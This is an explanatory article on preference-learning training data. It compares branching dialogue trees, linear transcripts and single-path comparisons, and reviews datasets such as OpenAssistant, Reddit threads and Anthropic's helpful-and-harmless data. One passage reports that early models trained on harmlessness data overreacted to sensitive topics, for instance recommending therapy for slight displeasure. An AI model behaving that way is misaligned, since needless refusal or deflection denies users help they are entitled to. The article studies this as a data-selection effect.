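# Branching dialogue trees and linear transcripts as training data for preference learning

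## What branching adds to a recorded conversation

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements by people or another language model about which of its outputs is better. This makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Preference learning comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text, and usually after the model has been trained to imitate example answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to give chat assistants much of their tone and format.

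Most of the theory deals with one prompt and one reply. A conversation has several replies, and each affects what the user writes next. Developers can record it as a linear transcript, a single line of messages with no alternatives after the opening. They can also go back to a point in the middle, have the model answer again, and continue the conversation from there to a new ending. Repeating this produces a dialogue tree. A tree takes more resources to produce, and its benefit depends on how the training method uses comparisons.

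A turn is one message by the user or the assistant, and training acts on the assistant's turns. The history is everything in the conversation before the reply being considered. Sibling replies are alternative assistant replies to the same history. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability.

### How comparisons train a model

A rater sees a history h and two replies, a and b, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such picks into scores. It supposes that every reply has a hidden score r, and that

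P(a beats b | h) = e^r(h,a) / (e^r(h,a) + e^r(h,b)) = σ(r(h,a) − r(h,b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a probability. The larger the gap between two scores, the more often the better reply wins: a gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 1 means that it wins about 73% of the time. Only the gap counts. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

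A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one such score for a history and a reply. Training fits it by minimising the average of

−log σ(r(h,a) − r(h,b)),

with a the reply that the rater chose. The penalty is heavy when the reward model scores the losing reply higher. In classic RLHF a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to earn high scores, with a second penalty for drifting away from the model it started as.

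Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the starting model and β for the strength of the drift penalty. For any given reward, the best policy under that penalty is

π(a|h) = π₀(a|h) · e^(r(h,a)/β) / Z(h),

where Z(h) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(h,a) = β log[π(a|h)/π₀(a|h)] + β log Z(h). Computing Z(h) would mean summing over every possible reply, which is far too expensive. But Z(h) depends on the history alone, so it drops out when one subtracts the rewards of two siblings. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

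−log σ( β log[π(a|h)/π₀(a|h)] − β log[π(b|h)/π₀(b|h)] ).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Its loss leaves out a normalizing term that depends on the conversation history. This term cancels only when both replies answer the same history, so replies from two different conversations can't form a pair.

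Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, replaces the pair with a group. The model writes G outputs for the same question (64 in that work), a reward model scores each one, and output i gets the number

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Every token, or word-piece, of output i receives the same Aᵢ. The algorithm then maximises the average over tokens of

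min( ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ ) − β·KL,

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, clip keeps that ratio near 1, and KL measures the distance from a reference model. Outputs that beat their group's average become more likely and the others less likely, in small steps.

### The shapes of conversation data

The simplest record is one transcript with one score, such as whether the conversation solved the user's problem. It contains no comparison, so a trainer has to compare the score with those of other conversations or with a prediction.

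Raters can also compare two whole conversations with the same opening. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue for this form in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* because only a full conversation reveals whether it reached its goal. For example, a seller who opens with a very high price looks foolish at that turn but may be following a good plan. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) describes a collection of about 11,000 Chinese dialogues, paired so that both dialogues in a pair respond to the same query. Five language models judged each pair on ten qualities and overall.

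Collecting a pair of replies only at the last turn is much cheaper. The earlier conversation is a long, fixed prompt, and raters compare two final replies to it. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators judged each pair, always at the final assistant turn. Trainers often reduce richer data to the same form. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual conversion, which treats all turns but the last as context and trains the model only on the last reply. The model then trains on histories that another model helped to write, rather than on its own, a mismatch known as covariate shift.

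In single-path comparisons, the rater chooses a reply at every turn, and the conversation continues only from the chosen reply. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected Anthropic's early data this way in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two replies, picked one and carried on from there. A typical conversation had about four comparisons. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a similar procedure, with comparisons at each turn and an average of 3.8 turns per dialogue. Meta then split every dialogue into turn-level examples.

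Single-path data contain sibling replies at every turn but, unlike a branching tree, do not show how the conversation would have continued after the rejected reply. The raters' choices also determine which conversation histories are recorded. Bai and colleagues asked workers to pick the more helpful reply in one dataset and the more harmful one in another, where the aim was to provoke bad behaviour. Conversations therefore drifted towards better exchanges in the first dataset and worse ones in the second. They believed this difference made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to continue conversations from the less harmful reply.

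A full tree continues two or more alternative replies, called siblings, at each turn until every path ends. *Conversation Forests* (Savage, 2025) trained models for medical interviews on such trees. A grader scores each ending, and an earlier reply gets the average score of all the endings that follow from it. The algorithm compares final replies with their siblings.

Dialogue trees and linear transcripts differ less than their names suggest. If a model holds ten separate conversations from the same opening message, its ten first replies are siblings, meaning alternative replies to the same history, and each has an ending attached. A GRPO group of ten such transcripts is a tree that branches once, at the root. From the second turn on, the histories differ and no reply has a sibling. A deeper tree can therefore add only siblings at later turns or more than one ending for each first reply.

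### Value, advantage and an example in two turns

Credit assignment means working out which turns caused a good or bad outcome. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on the problem for language models and states it in terms of three quantities. The value of a history, V(h), is the expected final score if a given policy continues from there. Q(h,a) is the expected final score if the assistant first gives reply a and the policy then continues. The advantage of the reply is the difference,

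A(h,a) = Q(h,a) − V(h),

or how much better reply a does than the policy's average at that point. Where a task ends in plain success or failure, V and Q are simply probabilities of success, as in *TreeHCA* (2026), a training method for agents that use tools.

Suppose a user reports that a script crashes and asks for a fix. The assistant has two turns, and in the first it either guesses a fix or asks for the error message. The final score is 1 if the script runs and 0 if it does not. The following numbers are invented. A first guess works 25% of the time, and a second guess after a failure works 20% of the time, so guessing succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40. If the assistant asks, the user pastes the message and the assistant reads it correctly 70% of the time, so asking succeeds with probability 0.70. The assistant currently guesses in 80% of conversations and asks in 20%.

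The value of the opening is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.46, so guessing has an advantage of −0.06 and asking has an advantage of +0.24. Once the user has pasted the message, the value is 0.70. The right fix then has an advantage of +0.30, and a misreading has an advantage of −0.70.

To a rater who sees only the two replies, the guess looks like an answer and the question looks like a delay. If seven raters in ten prefer the guess, the Bradley-Terry model scores it higher by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and training teaches the assistant to guess more. Hiring more raters would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the mistake. Lang and colleagues describe nearly the same case, in which a chatbot lacks information and asking may be the better move, but a rater can hardly tell without seeing the user's reaction and how the chatbot uses it.

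Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this habit of labelling explains why assistants so often presume one reading of an ambiguous request. They used simulated users to answer each clarifying question, let the model reply once more, and ranked the questions by how often that last reply matched what each user wanted. They trained three models with DPO on these rankings and, for comparison, trained the same models on rankings from an existing reward model built from more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences. They measured how well the final answers covered the users' intended ones (F1, out of 100). The rankings from simulated conversations led to higher scores for all three models: 32.8 against 28.3 for Llama 2, 36.5 against 30.9 for Llama 3 and 33.9 against 29.5 for Gemma.

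The gap supports judging a question by what follows it, but it probably overstates the effect of looking ahead, because the look-ahead rankings used the known correct answers, which the reward model did not have. Both methods also ranked clarifying questions against one another, so these figures do not show whether asking is better than guessing. A separate model in the same work could either ask or guess. Training on look-ahead preferences raised its score from 21.3 to 24.3 with Llama 2, while the average number of assistant turns rose from 1.12 to 1.56.

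In the script example, a rater could instead compare two finished transcripts, one that began with a guess and one that began with a question. The transcript that began with a question wins outright with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the one that began with a guess wins with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The rest are ties. Asking wins in 78% of the pairs that have a winner, so comparing whole conversations ranks the first replies correctly without a tree.

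Once the assistant takes a second turn, a linear transcript gives both turns the same credit, even if only one was good. Suppose the assistant asks a sensible question, receives the message and misreads it, so the conversation scores 0. In a large GRPO group with a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of about 0.50, the question and the misreading both get an advantage of roughly −0.92. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in agents that search for information: training punishes a good query in a failed run and rewards a wasted one in a lucky run. Over many transcripts these errors average out, leaving asking with a mean of +0.48 and guessing with −0.12, which are the true advantages divided by the standard deviation. They may not average out in a small batch, and in longer conversations more turns share a single number.

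A tree can continue each first reply several times, so that the averages approach 0.40 and 0.70 and depend less on one lucky ending. It can also return to the history with the pasted message and draw several second replies. These all follow the same good question, so comparing them penalizes the misreading, not the question. A tree with only one ending per first reply provides no more information about the first turn than a pair of transcripts.

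Single-path comparisons perform worst in this example if the rater sees only the replies. In seven out of ten conversations, the rater picks the guess and the conversation continues from it, so no error message appears. The data then contain few examples of the skill that would have made asking worthwhile.

### In what sense a sibling is a counterfactual

A reset means returning to an earlier point in a conversation and continuing again from there. This is easy with text because the model only needs the conversation up to that point as its input. Gao and colleagues call the results "counter-factual trajectories", and many papers use similar language. A stricter usage comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose account of causation separates interventions from counterfactuals. An intervention changes something and observes what happens next. A counterfactual concerns what would have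 happened in one particular past conversation if the assistant had replied differently and everything else had been the same.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, apply the distinction to generated text. Sampling again after a change gives "unrelated new observations" because the random draws are also new. A true counterfactual has to keep the old draws. This is possible for a language model because one can sample a token by adding Gumbel noise, a particular kind of random noise, to the model's score for each candidate and choosing the candidate with the highest total. Someone who stores the noise can then change one thing and replay the rest with the same noise. Surio and colleagues do this for search agents, where the document collection and the grader always return the same result for the same input.

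A user who gave up after reading a wrong guess cannot go back and receive a question instead, unaware of the guess. Nobody can record and replay the random variation in that person's behavior, either. A sibling branch contains what another user, or a language model playing one, wrote after the other reply, so it is evidence about how users respond on average.

That is usually enough for training. Zhang shows that if both branches restore the same state and then follow the same declared procedure, the average difference between their outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the effect of swapping the replies. Sharing noise between the branches reduces the estimate's variance without changing what it estimates. The condition about procedure needs the most care because the effect depends on how the conversation continues. Suppose the assistant in the script example read error messages correctly only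 three times in ten. Asking would then succeed with probability 0.30, while guessing would still succeed with probability 0.40. Even a perfectly built tree would teach the model to guess, which would be correct for that assistant but wrong for a better one.

Systems differ in how they continue each branch. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a system for training agents that use software tools, samples randomly at the fork and then always takes the most probable token, so each alternative gets one fixed continuation. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026), several coach replies branch from one history, and a simulated client answers each of them in several ways. Its comparisons therefore average over a range of client reactions, limited to those the simulator can produce.

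Another of Zhang's results shows that transcripts alone may not show even which reply is better. In the example, suppose half of all users have an error message to hand. Using information that the transcript leaves out, the assistant asks exactly those users for it and guesses for the others, and every conversation ends well. If guessing would have failed for the users it asked, and asking would have worked for everyone, then asking is better on average. If guessing would have worked for everyone, and asking would have failed for the users without a message, then guessing is better. The transcripts are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them doesn't help. Trying both replies on the same kind of user settles the question, provided that the second attempt restores the missing information along with the text.

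### What a tree costs

If a conversation has five assistant turns and three alternative replies at each turn, a full tree contains 3 replies at the first turn, 9 at the second, then 27, 81 and 243, for a total of 363 replies and 243 endings. Single-path comparisons, which continue only one of the three replies at each turn, need 15 replies, and a linear transcript needs 5. At ten turns, the single path needs 30 replies and the tree needs 88,572. Savage names this growth as the method's main limitation and kept the experiments to two turns per conversation.

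Branching only part of a conversation takes fewer replies than building a full tree. *Davinci-Tool* runs one main path to its end, forks only along that path, and lets every side branch finish without forking again. With B forks and K siblings at each, this gives at most 1 + B(K − 1) complete paths, or 11 for five forks and three siblings. If the conversation has five turns and forks at each one, the main path takes 5 replies and the side branches take another 30.

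| Shape, with five assistant turns | Assistant replies | User messages after the opening | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Two whole conversations | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Three siblings at the last turn only | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Single-path comparisons, three siblings per turn | 15 | 4 | 3, alike up to the last turn |
| One main path with finished side branches | 35 | 24 | 11 |
| Full tree, three siblings per turn | 363 | 120 | 243 |

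The work of producing the user's messages matters as much as the work of producing the assistant's. A person can write four follow-up messages, but hardly anyone will write 120 for one opening question, each in reply to a slightly different conversation, so large trees nearly always depend on a simulated user.

The endings of a tree are also less useful than one might expect from their number. Three siblings give three pairs to compare, so the full tree, which branches at 121 points, gives 363 pairs. Of these, 243 are at the last turn and only 3 at the first. Pairs that share a history are closely related, too. According to the textbook on RLHF, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on rankings of four to nine replies per prompt and found that the reward model overfitted when pairs from the same prompt were treated as independent examples, so OpenAI gave those pairs less weight. Savage's method addresses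 the uneven number of pairs across turns by normalising scores separately at each depth of the tree.

A five-turn tree that branches into three replies at every turn contains 363 replies, enough for 72 complete transcripts from the same opening. The transcripts would try 72 first replies once each, while the tree tries three and follows each to 81 endings. The transcripts are more useful if success depends on finding a good first reply that the model rarely gives. The tree is more useful if success depends on the fourth turn, because the 72 fourth replies in the transcripts probably all follow different histories, leaving no two replies to the same history to compare.

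## Reply trees made by people on Reddit and in OpenAssistant

A crowd can write a dialogue tree that would be too much work for one person. On the discussion site Reddit, people can reply to any comment, so a single comment often has several replies, and each reply may start its own exchange. Readers also vote comments up or down, so a Reddit thread is a dialogue tree with a score at each message. Researchers can download it instead of paying someone to write it.

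In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used these trees to train DialogRPT, a set of models that predict which of two replies to the same comment will get the bigger response. They measured response by width (the number of direct replies), depth (the length of the longest exchange that follows) and updown (upvotes minus downvotes). Width and depth are strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.86), but updown is only loosely related to either (about 0.35 and 0.33). Unlike votes, width and depth depend on what happened later in the conversation. But they reflect only how much people wrote, so a long angry argument can score as high as a useful exchange.

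### Why raw votes mislead

A small fraction of Reddit threads collects most of the votes and replies. A dull comment in a busy forum can therefore outscore a good one in a quiet forum. Early comments also have more time to attract attention, and people may vote for a comment partly because they see it is already popular. A model trained to predict raw vote and reply counts could do well by recognising popular forums and topics.

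Gao and colleagues dealt with this by training on pairs of replies. Both replies had to answer the same comment, which removes the effect of everything they share, including the forum, the topic and the thread's popularity. They also had to appear within an hour of each other, and the winner had to lead by a minimum margin in both absolute score and percentile rank. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could only be the loser of a pair. The training loss was the same as for a reward model.

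About 88 million of the 133 million pairs in the full training set compare two human replies. The others pair a human reply with a random or machine-generated one, and were used to train a separate classifier of how human a reply sounds. The training comments came from 2011 and 2012. The test used 5,000 pairs per measure from 2013, on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method of picking the winner | Width | Depth | Updown |
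|---|---|---|---|
| Reply that a dialogue model finds more probable | 51.3% | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Reply from which a model can better predict the comment it answers | 57.1% | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| Length of the reply | 59.5% | 54.3% | 53.1% |
| Average score of the reply's words | 59.6% | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| DialogRPT | 75.2% | 69.5% | 68.3% |

A dialogue model's own probabilities are little help in predicting which replies people will respond to. Training a model to imitate conversation evidently does not teach it this, and the sibling pairs supply the missing information.

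Pairing doesn't remove every confounder. In a fast thread, a fifty-minute head start is still a large advantage, and so is a better position on the screen. Length alone predicts which reply gets more direct answers 59.5% of the time, and DialogRPT may be using it too. To get a cleaner measure, Gao and colleagues showed each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, without any votes, to five judges. A weighted sum of the three DialogRPT scores agreed with the judges on 62.9% of the pairs. Multiplying that sum by the score for sounding human raised agreement to 79.2%, so much of the final agreement comes from detecting unnatural text. The best-fitting weights were 1.0 for updown, 0.48 for depth and −0.50 for width, so once the other two scores were taken into account, the judges tended to prefer replies that were less likely to draw many direct answers.

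Training an assistant to maximise depth might also teach it to ask questions whether or not it needs the answers. Comments with "why" or "how" tend to start longer exchanges, while those with "lol" or "awesome" tend to end them.

### How an OpenAssistant tree grew

OpenAssistant, an open-source project to build a chatbot, asked volunteers to write both sides of assistant conversations, whereas Reddit commenters are not trying to act as assistants. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 contain only an opening prompt that has not yet received a reply, and 10,968 are complete. The cleaned set that OpenAssistant (2023) released for training has 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages, an average of about 8.6 messages per tree.

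The project's website gave each volunteer one small task at a time. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, reply as the user (called the "prompter"), label a message for quality and spam, or rank several assistant replies. A lottery chose which opening prompts to continue, because far more people wanted to write prompts than answer them. Three reviewers checked each chosen prompt, and the tree then grew until it reached a target size.

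Because the work was split this way, little was lost when a volunteer left. But successive user messages in a conversation could come from different people, and someone who wrote a follow-up question had no problem of their own for the assistant to solve. The trees therefore contain plausible next messages but can't show whether a conversation met anyone's original need.

Kilcher and colleagues published the collection settings, which changed over time, but did not publish a count of siblings at each depth. The published settings allow at most two assistant replies per user message, one user reply per assistant reply, and five levels, with a target of nine messages. If a tree fills up level by level, it reaches nine messages with one opening prompt, two assistant replies, one follow-up to each, and two answers to each follow-up (1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9). Such a tree has one pair of siblings at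 the first assistant turn and two pairs at the second. The totals roughly fit this pattern. Excluding unanswered prompts, the whole collection has about 1.75 assistant replies per user message, compared with 2 in the nine-message tree.

The settings called for three rankings of each set of siblings. The project merged them with a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method devised by Nicolaus Tideman. For every two replies, the method counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts these results in order, starting with the strongest, and skips any that contradict those already accepted. With only two siblings, this is a simple majority vote. The method matters more with three, because majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, if three people rank the replies A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B, then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats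 A by 4 to 3. Ranked pairs accepts the first two results and drops the third, which gives the order A, B, C.

OpenAssistant's rankers saw the conversation so far and the competing replies, but not the messages that followed each reply, even where volunteers had written them. So although OpenAssistant collected dialogue trees, its rankings, like those in single-path data, don't account for how the conversation went after each reply.

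*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) suggests that such rankings may miss how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. It used a tree search to rank replies by how the conversation turned out in two tasks, emotional support and persuading someone to donate to charity. Two people then judged 160 pairs of replies from each task. When they disagreed with the search, they had often called the pair a tie, perhaps because they could not foresee how the conversation would develop. Some of those pairs may instead have been real ties, with the search picking up noise.

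### Training on the whole tree or on its best path

The OpenAssistant team used the trees in three stages. First they trained a model to imitate the assistant's messages in conversations sampled from the trees, with the user's messages as context only. Then they trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to run reinforcement learning against that reward model on user messages that had no reply yet.

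The last stage had mixed effects. For a version of Meta's LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters, it raised the rating in a chat contest judged by language models from 979 to 1068, and average accuracy on a set of language-understanding tests from 68.0 to 68.5. The score on OpenAI's general evaluations fell from 0.52 to 0.51, and the score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues noted that OpenAI had reported larger and more uniform gains for InstructGPT. They suspected that the cause was their reward model, which was trained on replies written by people but was used to score replies written by a language model. Branching could not have prevented this mismatch, because people also wrote the sibling replies in the trees.

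Other developers soon stopped using most of the tree. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced a way to fine-tune large models with little memory, kept only the top-ranked reply at each level. In a nine-message tree, that means keeping two of the six assistant replies. The 9,209 conversations that remained were used to train models called Guanaco by imitation alone, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. GPT-4 graded their answers to 80 stand-alone prompts as a percentage of ChatGPT's score. Guanaco with 33 billion parameters got 97.8%, and OpenAssistant's own RLHF model of the same size, trained on the same collection, got 94.9%. With margins of error of about four points each, the two models are level.

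On this test, discarding the lower-ranked replies did no visible harm, though the rankings still helped by showing which replies to keep. The test has no later turns, so it could not have measured any benefit from training on several branches of a conversation. Text quality seems to have mattered more than quantity. At 13 billion parameters, the same recipe scored 90.4% with the OpenAssistant paths and 62.5% with the preferred replies from Anthropic's data, which supplied 160,800 examples.

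OpenAssistant's team also trained Falcon, an open model with 40 billion parameters, on only the top-ranked paths. It reached a chat rating of 1192, ahead of ChatGPT at 1110. A second version, trained on OpenAssistant conversations mixed with other instruction data, reached only 1053 but did better on OpenAI's evaluations (0.44 against 0.26). Because the second version also learned from code, mathematics and other material, the difference between their scores is weak evidence about the value of the extra branches.

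### When only the preferred reply continues

Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, by contrast, are single-path comparisons. The two replies at each turn came from the same model or from different ones, mostly models with 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues chose their regular crowdworkers for the quality and variety of their writing, without checking how well the workers' preferences matched anyone else's. The data include 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, excluding those in which the worker had only the weakest preference.

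If workers always continue from the reply they prefer, later histories should be better than the ones the model would create for itself. A deployed model sends whichever reply it happens to produce, which would be the worse of two attempts half the time. As a rough estimate, then, only one in eight of its conversations would contain just the better replies after three turns, whereas all of them would if a worker always picked the better reply. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its workers on about 63% of comparisons, which is roughly what one would expect from two people who are each right three times in four and err independently (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625). At that accuracy, 42% of histories would contain only the better replies after three turns, more than three times the share in the model's own conversations. The selection was stronger still for the 52,000 helpfulness comparisons in which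 a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) had already picked the replies from a larger number of drafts, usually 16.

In the harmlessness data, selection ran in the opposite direction, since workers continued from the more harmful reply. Some early models trained on both datasets overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, for instance by recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, but beyond the first turn the data contained no examples of such a response. This supports the worry about selection but doesn't isolate its effect, because a flat refusal is also much easier to learn than a good explanation.

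The preference models were slightly more accurate on the first turn of a conversation, and after that their accuracy barely changed with the number of turns. But the test conversations had gone through the same selection as the training conversations, so this result does not show whether the models are less accurate on other conversation histories. A direct test would continue conversations from the rejected replies and measure accuracy on those continuations.

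The bias may matter less than the calculation suggests. Preference training makes the preferred kind of reply more common, so the trained model's conversation histories shift in the same direction as the selected data. Some mismatch with the original model may even help. The bias does the most harm where the trained model still gives bad replies, because the data have too few examples of how to recover from them. OpenAssistant's trees can supply some, since volunteers could also continue from lower-ranked sibling replies.

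Selection can also apply to models instead of replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes this in PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations with 1,500 people. The first turn offered replies from several of 21 models, and all later candidates came from the model whose reply the person had preferred. Later turns therefore compare one model's replies with each other and exclude people who disliked that model at the start.

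*MultiTalk* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021), a set of human-written conversations, avoids this drift by choosing at random which lines to continue. Writers started from a scene with two characters, such as strangers on a train reading the same book. At each point one writer produced ten different next lines, and three of these continued to the next turn. A full tree with ten replies at every point over six turns would need 1,111,110 lines per scene. Continuing three of every ten reduces this to 3,640, and the actual average was 2,673, for a total of 320,804 sentences from 120 scenes.

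Random pruning keeps the later histories typical of what the writers produced, good and bad. People still wrote those histories, so a model trained on them faces the same mismatch between its training data and its own conversations as OpenAssistant's models did. MultiTalk also has no preference rankings. Dou and colleagues instead used the branches to train a model to write lines that would draw a given emotion from the other character. A classifier labelled the emotion of every line, and the target for each line came from the replies that followed it. OpenAssistant's rankings did not use later replies.

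### Human comparisons since 2025

In more recent collections, people mostly judge replies written by language models. Zhang and colleagues released the largest, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Each conversation had two to four turns. A person picked the best of four replies at each turn and wrote the message that began every turn after the first.

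Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that models asked the same question several times tend to give answers that reflect the same values, which limits what people can express by comparing siblings. For everyday prompts, a set of four ordinary samples contained an answer reflecting traditional values, such as religion and family authority, only 15% of the time on average. In the other sets, someone who wanted such an answer could not express that preference by choosing among the four. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

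They then trained models to favour particular values, using the opening prompts from PRISM and a GPT-4o judge in place of human raters. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict, while those fine-tuned on the deliberately varied samples won around 70% to 90% of the time. Varied answers from one model also worked better than independent samples from 21 models. The experiments cover only first turns, but in any tree, additional siblings are wasted if they all reflect the same choice.

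*HelpSteer3-Preference* has 40,476 human comparisons and takes its user messages from logs of real conversations. NVIDIA wanted no text from ChatGPT in the data, so it had other models rewrite the assistant's earlier turns. The raters saw only the rewritten version. Rewriting removes the upward selection found in Anthropic's helpfulness data, since nobody picked the earlier replies for their quality. It can also leave user messages that don't fit the replies before them. For example, a user may have written "shorten the third paragraph" about a reply whose replacement has only two paragraphs.

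For *InterMT* (2025), AI agents expanded each opening question into at least eight conversations that mix text and images. People then made 32,459 preference annotations of both individual turns and whole conversations.

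## A test of judging each reply against judging the whole conversation

OpenAssistant's rankers and Anthropic's crowdworkers judged each reply without seeing where it would lead. Researchers who evaluate chatbots have measured what people notice and miss when they judge this way. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared five ways for crowdworkers to evaluate dialogue models. The team, mostly at Facebook AI Research, wanted to rank models and did not train any on the results, but one of the methods closely matches single-path comparisons and another closely matches comparisons of whole conversations.

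### Choosing at every turn or at the end

In the turn-by-turn method, a worker chats with what looks like one partner. After sending each message, the worker sees two replies in random order, one from each model. The worker picks one and gives a reason, and the conversation continues from the chosen reply.

In the whole-conversation method, a worker reads two finished conversations side by side, each with a different model, and picks the better speaker. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) developed this method for chatbots in *ACUTE-EVAL*. The conversations can be with people or can be self-chats, in which a model plays both sides. Self-chats cost almost nothing to produce.

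In the remaining methods, a worker talks to a single model, marks each reply as good or not, and scores the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end.

Every conversation with a person opened with "Hi!" and ran for six messages per speaker. The person played a character described in two sentences. Workers answered one of three questions: which reply or speaker they would prefer in a long conversation, which sounded more human, or which was more interesting.

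All three comparisons included BlenderBot3B, a model with 2.7 billion parameters that its developers trained on Reddit and then fine-tuned on dialogues. Smith and colleagues compared it with the same model without a minimum reply length of 20 tokens, a version with 90 million parameters, and a model of equal size trained on Reddit alone. They expected BlenderBot3B to be better each time, so they treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method.

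| Opponent of BlenderBot3B | Question | Turn by turn: choices won | Turn by turn: conversations won | Whole conversations with people | Whole self-chats | Final score, one model at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | Preference | 67% | 74% | 77% | 82% | 58% |
| | Humanness | 68% | 79% | 77% | 83% | 59% |
| | Interest | 70% | 84% | 85% | 73% | 65% |
| Smaller model | Preference | 52% | 49% | 56% | 55% | 60% |
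| | Humanness | 56% | 54% | 61% | 55% | 66% |
| | Interest | 52% | 55% | 59% | 57% | 64% |
| Reddit training only | Preference | 82% | 93% | 70% | 66% | 71% |
| | Humanness | 84% | 93% | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| | Interest | 75% | 85% | 59% | 64% | 70% |

The turn-by-turn figures leave out the first reply, which was usually a greeting. Workers preferred BlenderBot3B's first reply to the smaller model's only 26% to 31% of the time, perhaps because the larger model said "Hi" or "Hello" less often. Smith and colleagues dropped this turn after seeing the results, so the method looks slightly better than it would have in a fresh test.

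A model wins a conversation if workers choose its reply on more turns than the other model's. Counting wins this way exaggerates how well workers tell the models apart on a single turn. If workers choose a model's reply 67% of the time and each conversation has five independent choices, that model wins about 80% of conversations. It is therefore fairer to compare the share of individual choices with the single verdicts on whole conversations. By that measure, judging whole conversations separated models more clearly when they differed in reply length or model size, while judging each turn separated them more clearly when they differed in fine-tuning.

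### Why the methods favoured different models

The model trained only on Reddit often gave replies that made little sense after the previous message. A worker in the middle of a conversation notices this immediately, especially with a sensible alternative beside it, but someone who only reads two finished conversations may miss it. The workers' reasons fit this explanation, since those who chose BlenderBot3B often used words such as "follows", "responds" and "contradicts".

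A few extra words make little difference in one reply, but over six replies the model that writes more stands out. Workers who chose BlenderBot3B in this comparison often used the words "information" and "detailed" in their reasons, while those who chose the other version used words such as "simple" and "short". Smith and colleagues had no independent measure of whether the longer replies were better, so a method that amplifies a bias towards long answers would also look sensitive.

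The difference between the large and small models was close to the limit of what either method could detect. With the average number of judgements, a win rate had to reach roughly 57% turn by turn, or 55% for whole conversations, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. None of the smaller model's turn-by-turn averages reached the turn-by-turn threshold, and the whole-conversation results were at or slightly above its threshold. Scoring one model at a time separated the two models best, but the results were less repeatable. Win rates from those scores varied by 14 to 16 percentage points between 45-minute blocks of work, compared with 6 to 9 for self-chats.

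No method was best in all three comparisons. Mixing one turn-by-turn judgement with every five judgements of self-chats gave preference win rates of 80%, 54% and 69%, but did not consistently beat either method alone. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

### How much work a clear answer takes

For each pair of models and each question, workers spent an average of 5.73 hours on 231 turn-by-turn choices (about 1.5 minutes each) and 6.03 hours on 324 whole-conversation judgements (about 1.1 minutes each). Smith and colleagues found that the time needed to find a significant difference between two models roughly followed the win rates.

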